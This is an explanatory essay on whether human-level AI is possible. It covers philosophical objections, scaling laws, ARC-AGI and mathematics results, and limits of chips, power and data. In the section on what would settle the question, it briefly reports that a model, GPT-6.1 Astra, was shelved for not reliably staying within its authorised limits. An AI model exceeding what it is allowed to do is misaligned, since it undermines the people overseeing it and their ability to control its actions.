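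This evidence only covers intelligence up to the level of a crow. Slides by Shulman on the website of MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, give three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. Evolution may easily reach the level of a crow or a chimpanzee but have great difficulty going further. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have acquired a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. All its descendants would then have benefited from that luck, and the octopus would be weaker evidence than it seems.

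Some philosophers reject the objection because they think we should favour theories on which more observers exist. In the example, easy evolution produces intelligent life on 100 million times as many planets as hard evolution, so by this rule our existence is strong evidence that evolution was easy. But the same rule also favours a huge universe over a small one without any astronomical evidence, which many philosophers find absurd.

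Even if evolution could easily produce intelligence, repeating the process could take a great deal of computing. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, reports Bostrom and Shulman's view that matching the computing power of the whole evolutionary process would take more than another century of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. Engineers could presumably skip much of that computation, since evolution selected for survival and much of the process went into developing things like immune systems. They can also study existing brains, which would be just as useful if evolution had produced them only through an extremely unlikely event. The emulation argument is therefore safer than the evolutionary one.

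### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains a true statement it can't prove. A computer program that proves theorems is such a system. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that the unprovable statement is true, so no program can equal the human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument at length.

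The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows that the system is consistent. She may have good reasons to believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but she would have no way to check this for a program complicated enough to match everything her own mind can do. People also contradict themselves, so Gödel's theorem may not apply to them. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made fun of the argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, and nobody concludes that Lucas is less intelligent.

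Chalmers thinks Lucas and Penrose are wrong, but he also argues that AI could be possible even if they were right. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, but thinks it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes. His theory would therefore rule out AGI on today's chips but leave it possible on other hardware.

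### Skill and understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that much of human skill doesn't consist of following rules. Most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they stay upright, and experienced drivers brake without consulting a list of rules. On his view, programmers can't give a computer such skills by writing rules for it, because nobody can state what the rules would be.

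This was a good prediction about expert systems, whose builders tried to do that in the 1980s. It applies much less to systems that learn. Nobody writes down the rules a language model uses to choose its next word, because training sets its parameters automatically. Chalmers notes that even Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of this kind, such as a network of simple connected units.

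John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer running a program needn't understand anything. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the book he passes out answers that a native speaker would find sensible, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

Searle's story assumes that the answers are good, so it can't show that a computer is unable to produce good answers. He may be right about understanding, but an employer who pays for translations would get them whether or not the computer understood them. Chalmers deals with Searle's objection by defining intelligence, for the purposes of his argument, entirely in terms of behaviour. All the main tests of AGI also measure what a system can do. Searle's argument is important for other questions, such as whether an AI could be conscious.

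### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the most recent case that AGI is impossible. They accept that the mind is physical, but argue that computers can only run mathematical models and that nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system such as a human being in a changing environment. They conclude that no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

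The technical part concerns non-ergodic processes, in which the average over many individuals differs from what one individual experiences over time. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. If every player starts with $100, the average grows by 5% a round and reaches about $13,150 after 100 rounds, but a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends with 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average, so it is a poor prediction of what will happen to a typical player.

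Learning programs face a related problem, because training finds parameters that make few mistakes on past examples. Statisticians can guarantee good results on new cases only if those cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that the past doesn't reveal.

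Landgrebe and Smith also answer two common replies to their argument. The first is that mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They point out that this doesn't show that training will ever find the right network, or that there is a fixed function to find. The second is that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including the brain, as the physicist David Deutsch proposed. They answer that this is an unproven conjecture, and that such a simulation would require knowing the exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles.

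Both answers are reasonable, and the second raises a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain atom by atom. But Chalmers's emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. An AI that doesn't copy a brain needs no measurements of one, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without containing a model of the grandmaster.

People also lack this guarantee. A lawyer who trained in 1980 had never seen a case of internet fraud, and nothing guaranteed that she would handle her first one well. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to such novelty without preparation, and they agree that the human brain can do this. They therefore accept that at least one physical system can do it, although nobody has a mathematical model of that system. To show that AGI is impossible, they would have to show that engineers can't build another such system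 without a model, even though evolution produced the brain without one.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail when given material unlike anything in their training. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 fit poorly with this, though Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the open-ended world they have in mind is much harder.

### A proof about learning from data

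van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that a computer could have a human mind in principle. They claim to have proved that nobody can build one in practice by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real developer. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation together with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that does slightly better than guessing:

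chance of a human-like response ≥ chance of guessing one + a small margin

If there are 1,000 possible responses to each situation and a person might give ten of them, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that, and her method can fail often, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof shows that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve one that computer scientists already know to be hard. The hard problem is to determine, from a set of inputs with yes-or-no answers, which of two cases is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and one of the two is guaranteed. With a fast learning method, one could train a program on some of the examples and test it on new ones. If it beat a coin toss, the first case would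 be true; otherwise, the second would be. If a standard conjecture in computer science is correct, nobody can solve the hard problem quickly, so no such learning method exists.

"Hard" here means that the time needed grows explosively with the size of the problem. Suppose a method's running time doubles with each binary digit added to the description of a situation. At a billion steps a second, 60 digits would take about 37 years, and 100 digits would take 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because putting the pieces together would be just as hard.

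Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The hard problem can involve almost any pattern of inputs and answers, including ones designed to be unlearnable, as in cryptography. The proof therefore rules out a method that learns every such pattern, but Dr Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, which is one highly structured pattern. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey the rules of grammar. Her method could work on this data and fail on the hard problem without any contradiction.

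Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out tasks computers can already do. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about human behaviour, so one could replace the data with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which computers have been doing since 2012. It would apply equally to the trivial task of learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

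A repaired proof would need to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. For example, networks designed for images learn them quickly because their structure suits the patterns that images tend to contain. Nobody has proved that a suitable bias for AGI can't be found. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite either, so human behaviour may still be too hard to learn.

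Even a successful repair might not rule out AGI as the economic tests define it. Dr Ingenia has to imitate people, but a machine can qualify as HLMI by any method that works. For example, a program can learn chess by playing against itself, without any examples of human play, and its moves may look very unlike a human's.

### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun raised a different objection on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. His example was chess. People are terrible at it compared with machines because they can't remember enough positions to search through them properly.

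Demis Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any practical system has to specialise to some extent. But he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning that with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. He thought people's invention of chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, was more remarkable than their imperfect play.

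LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to the trading platform Webull. He conceded that the brain could in theory compute anything, but said it would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems and could represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

LeCun's point is based on the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a rule gives a yes or a no for each possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 sets, and a learner has seen the result for 1,023 of them. Two rules fit what it has seen, one with a yes for the last set and one with a no. If every rule is equally likely, the learner can only guess the last result, however intelligent it is.

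In ordinary life, some rules are much more likely than others. If 1,023 similar tax returns all qualified for a refund, the next one probably will too. Accountants rely on such regularities, and machines can too. The theorem therefore rules out only a system that is good at every conceivable task, which nobody is trying to build.

Economic tests of AGI require much less. The charter's test and HLMI cover only work that people do, so a system could pass both and still fail, as people do, at nearly every mathematically possible task. If LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised, AGI may even be easier to build, because a machine has to match only the abilities that people have.

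His criticism of the definitions is stronger. In a paper covered by The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, he and his colleagues argue that definitions such as OpenAI's are either impossible to measure or internally inconsistent. The "most" in OpenAI's charter is certainly hard to measure. This makes it difficult to say when AGI has arrived, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a machine that can do an accountant's job.

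### What possibility implies about dates

People could always see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines in the 1480s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A forecaster in Leonardo's time might have reasoned correctly that human flight was possible, but could not have worked out from that when it would happen.

People who agree that AGI is possible have disagreed just as widely about when it will arrive. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, and wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis, who considers the brain an approximate Turing machine, said in January that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. A month earlier,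 his co-founder Shane Legg had said that a minimal form of AGI could arrive as early as 2028.

The arguments that general AI is possible give forecasters a reason not to put all their probability on "never", but no way to divide the rest between this decade and the next few centuries. That depends on whether anyone has a method that works, and in 2010 Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

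## Whether present methods are enough

AI companies are betting that their present methods are enough to build AGI. They train a very large neural network to predict text, train it further by trial and error, and let it reason at length and use other software. If they are right, AGI requires only scaling up these methods and a lot of engineering. If they are wrong, it will require a new discovery, and nobody can say when that will happen.

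Engineering and discovery are hard to separate. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Someone who expects another decade of small changes can therefore believe that present methods are enough, even if they still need many improvements.

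### What scaling laws predict

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Its average error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters or data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version of this curve, or scaling law, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

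L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from several hundred training runs.

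"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, which takes about 100 times the training compute, the loss falls to 1.81. This halves the part of the loss that scaling can remove. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%, and under this formula no amount of scaling would raise it above about 18%.

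The constants are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the curve in 2024 and put E at 1.82, so the formula does not reliably predict where improvement ends.

The formula also predicts only the error, not which abilities a model will have. An employer can't tell from a rise from 14% to 16% whether the model can now prepare a tax return. Most tokens are ordinary words that don't affect whether the tax is right, but the loss counts each of them as much as the crucial figure. An ability can also appear quite suddenly while the error falls smoothly, because a small improvement can make a large difference to a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

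Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down. They leave open whether new abilities will keep pace with effective compute or need ever larger increases in it, and they think present methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. This concern is separate from whether companies can obtain enough chips and data to keep scaling.

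### What developers added to pretraining

Pretraining alone made little progress on some tests. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. By Chollet's account, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

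OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This way, a model can learn methods that nobody wrote down for it.

Reinforcement learning also makes it worthwhile to let a model reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps, tries different approaches and abandons those that fail, so a user can get a better answer by giving it more computing time, without waiting for a larger model. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others, using an average of about three hours of its "Pro-level" computing per question.

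Tools let a language model do things it can't do, or can't do reliably, on its own, such as exact calculation. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model built its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route. It later added programs for combat and for the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

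The argument for present methods is that each of these additions overcame a weakness that had looked fundamental, and that developers have had only a few years to improve them. The main weakness in this argument is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. A program can check a proof or test a piece of code, but it can't check a company's five-year strategy, and the results may not be clear for five years. Present methods are enough only if skills learned on tasks that a program can check carry over to other tasks, or if developers find another way to grade those other tasks.

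### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun thinks that AI needs a world model, an internal model for predicting the consequences of its actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, because she already knows how objects move and can predict what will happen if the car leaves the road without having to try it. LeCun doubts that a system can learn this from text, because people rarely write down what everyone knows about the physical world. He proposes training systems on video and other sensory data to predict the important features of what comes next instead of every pixel.

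LeCun has also argued that language models can't produce long, correct answers because their mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer irreparably wrong, a 1,000-token answer has only about a 0.004% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that models can't correct their mistakes, but those trained to reason often do. The argument about world models is stronger. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which are a kind of world model, but what happens in a kitchen can't be captured by such a compact set of rules.

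Gary Marcus's main objection is that neural networks are unreliable. He argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that they are best suited to jobs where rough results will do, such as labelling holiday photos, and much less suited to medicine or driving, where a mistake in an unusual case can kill someone. He recommends combining them with symbolic systems, programs that apply explicit rules. For many jobs, as in the earlier accounting example, reliability determines whether AI is worth using.

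In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that enough training data can produce almost any skill, so a system's skill is weak evidence of how it would cope with something new. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" because the industry had concentrated on language models (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, 2026).

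Demis Hassabis, Google's AI chief, makes a similar complaint. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so if an accountant corrects the model on Monday, it will make the same mistake on Tuesday unless the correction is in its notes. A new employee, by contrast, would gradually get better at the whole job. Although Hassabis thinks present methods lack something important, he expects AGI by 2028 or 2029.

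### What researchers say in polls

The most cited poll appears in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The report drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of 475 people. TechSpot reports that 76% of those surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, the panel identified gaps in long-term planning and understanding of cause and effect, as well as several that Hassabis later listed. Francesca Rossi, who led the project, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks".

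This is good evidence that most of the respondents didn't think scaling alone would be enough. But companies weren't relying on scaling alone even then, and it is unclear whether the respondents counted reinforcement learning as a current approach or a new one. They also answered before nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026, including those most directly about reasoning.

The news site Cybernews asked far fewer people a more useful question in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of the 103 respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Another 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. For superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle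 l'humanité ?*.

The poll can't show whether most AI researchers think a breakthrough is needed. Its 103 respondents chose to answer an online questionnaire, and anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI could take part, even if the paper had not been peer reviewed. Even if they were a random sample, the 52.4% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The drop from 76% to 52% also doesn't show that researchers have become more optimistic, because the two polls asked different people different questions.

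Of the 103 Cybernews respondents, 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought it would take a breakthrough. At least 19 must therefore have held both views, as Hassabis does.

### Results on unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet's benchmarks are the most direct test of his objection, because he designed them to reward adaptation over stored knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder). The comparison exaggerates the progress, since competition entries had to run on limited hardware, but the puzzles no longer separate people from machines.

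Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, and in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

Part of this rise comes from the scoring formula. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is

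(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. A fivefold improvement in efficiency can therefore look like a twenty-five-fold improvement in ability.

But Astra's result is impressive by any formula. ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need far more exploration than people even after it learned to solve the games. With the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the typical human player. Its scores also show how much the harness matters:

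| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra needed a great deal of reasoning to get a mediocre score. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, the amount of effort hardly affected its score. So its main difficulty was probably having to work things out again from its notes, rather than understanding the games.

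GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the benchmark. The 38.3% is probably not exactly comparable with the 7.8%, since it is almost five times as high and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold improvement.

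These results weaken the objection about memory, because ordinary software supplied much of what the model lacked, but they don't remove it. Retaining reasoning through a single game is much easier than improving at a job over a year, and Astra loses the shorthand it invents for one game before it starts the next.

### Why a high score may not mean general ability

A system can do well on a benchmark without being general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, designed for the benchmark's grid puzzles and trained only on them. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model scored 76% on the public puzzles, about what o3 had scored on a different set, but it can't write a letter, and it scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

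Developers may also have trained large models for this kind of test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without using the real ones. The Decoder compares the result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

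Human help can also make a test score misleading. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness that people had written for that game, but it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score mostly reflected the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems approach the maximum score. They also cite evidence that questions from many widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data. Even a test with no leaks covers only the kinds of task its designers could write down and grade. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of specialist questions with short, fixed answers. A perfect score would show remarkable knowledge, but employers don't hire people to answer unrelated exam questions.

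### Mathematics and open-ended research

Mathematics gives stronger evidence, because nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Astra was tested on a corrected version of the set. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

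Experts had not expected that proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, generalists with top records on short-range questions, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The seven Millennium problems, chosen in 2000, include the Riemann hypothesis.

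The proof is almost certainly correct. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who produced it with Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it within a day, using several independent checkers.

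The proof's implications for AI are harder to judge. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics beyond his expertise. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say whether Claude found either. Alpöge also used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic trained it only with the methods it uses for its public models.

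Even so, the proof is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people have already written. It is much weaker evidence about how well they will do work that no program can check. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will still struggle to plan a wedding after they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

In the same month, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity that he had developed with Astra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the theory as unverified and contested. Lean could at most confirm that the equations follow from the assumptions, not that the assumptions describe our universe. In mathematics, Lean likewise cannot confirm that a formal statement expresses the intended problem. When Anthropic released a proof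 about how hard certain algebraic calculations are, it acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement matched the problem as mathematicians understand it.

Open-ended research also requires deciding what to work on. An agent could write correct code, run every experiment and report the results accurately, but still answer an unimportant question. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In another November project, the physicist Nathaniel Craig proposed a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the leading theory of subatomic particles, on a grid of points in space and time, and Astra led the detailed proof work. Such collaborations provide little evidence that a model could choose a good question by itself.

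### What would settle the question

Several sceptical predictions have failed. Deep learning didn't hit a wall in 2022, and language models later solved the puzzles that Chollet designed to expose their weaknesses. But the systems that solved them were no longer just text predictors. Marcus can point out that Lean and the programs Astra writes for itself are symbolic systems of the kind he recommended. Chollet's claim that language models delayed AGI can't be tested, because nobody knows what researchers would otherwise have discovered.

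The objections about reliability, physical skill and learning on the job still apply. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, and no robot can do what LeCun expects of an eight-year-old. It is still unclear whether these problems need a breakthrough or only more engineering.

A trial in a real workplace would be more informative than another puzzle. A company could give an AI system and several new employees the same job for six months, with the same documents and the same corrections from colleagues. A second copy of the system would do the same job but have its notes erased every week. If the first copy kept improving as the new employees did, on cases unlike those it had already seen, the objection about continual learning would be much weaker, whether the system stored its lessons in its parameters or in a file. If it did no better than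 the second copy, the objection would look much stronger.

Another sign, Sarma and colleagues suggest, would be AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help. They think people who expect AGI to be far off would then have to revise their assumptions. Open-ended research would test whether the system can decide what is worth finding out, which software projects often don't. The fairest judges would be experts who didn't know whether a person or a machine had done the work.

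The sceptics' case that present methods are inadequate would be much stronger if several generations of models, each with about ten times the effective compute of the last, kept making the same mistakes in the workplace while their exam scores rose. One failed trial wouldn't establish this, since GPT-5.5 failed at ARC-AGI-3 only months before Astra mastered it.

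## Whether there is enough compute, data, power and money

Giving each new generation of models ten times the effective compute of the last takes more chips, electricity, data and money. A shortage of any of these could slow progress even if present methods are enough to reach AGI.

The best-known study of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. The largest training runs then used about 5×10^25 FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of this growth would multiply it by about 4,100, giving 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030. That is about 10,000 times what GPT-4 used, as large a step as the one to GPT-4 from GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. The study then estimated the largest run that each limit would allow by 2030:

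| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays between steps | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

The limit in the last row arises because chips must do some training steps one after another, which restricts how much training fits into a few months. That limit is still distant. The study concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that electricity was likely to run short first, then chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, an update from September 2025, again found that the trends could continue until 2030.

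### Chips

A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024, or newer chips with the same total computing power. The 2024 study assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to be equivalent to about 100 million H100s.

The supply of AI chips has grown faster than that requires. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If that rate holds, the total will pass 100 million H100 equivalents in the second half of 2027.

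Chips are still scarce because demand has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages that spring. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want, so they risk turning customers away or paying for idle chips.

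In 2024 the main obstacles to making more chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processors. New packaging plants need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that customers still wanted more.

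AI companies can partly replace Nvidia's chips with Google's. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. But Google's chips also need advanced packaging and memory. Using chips more efficiently also helps. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

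### Electricity

The 2024 study based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

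American power stations have a total capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts, so the country could supply 6 gigawatts, but delivering that much to one place is difficult. Even an aluminium smelter, one of the most power-intensive kinds of factory, uses only about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

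Companies can build a gas or solar plant in under two years. But the average wait to connect a new plant to the American grid had reached five years by 2024, and a new transmission line takes about ten. An AI company can avoid part of this delay by generating electricity next to its data centre. The study estimated that by 2030 generating power on site would add about 40% to the cost of the chips, which a company expecting large profits could afford.

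A company can also spread one training run over several sites, which have to exchange results after each batch of data. If an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connected the sites, each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million exchanges, more than enough for 2×10^29 FLOP. The connections would need to carry far more data than a single present-day switch can handle, but companies can install many switches and cables for a small fraction of what the chips cost. The study's central estimate was that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 gigawatts this way.

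Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data center site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching the equivalent of 760,000 H100s at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. At that rate, one site would have the equivalent of 20 million H100s by early 2029. Announced plans are somewhat below this trend. The largest, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, when the trend would give about 5 million.

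### Data

Developers get the best results by increasing a model's parameters and its training data together. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. The study estimated that the indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. Using all of it would allow about 30 times as much data and 30 times as many parameters. Training would then use about 900 times the compute, or about 8×10^28 FLOP, which is less than half of the 2030 target.

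The size of the stock is uncertain. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, whose work the study drew on, had a high estimate four times as large. They expected developers to use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Much of the text on the web is also too poor to be useful, and one well-known project to filter it discarded about 85%. But developers can train on good text several times.

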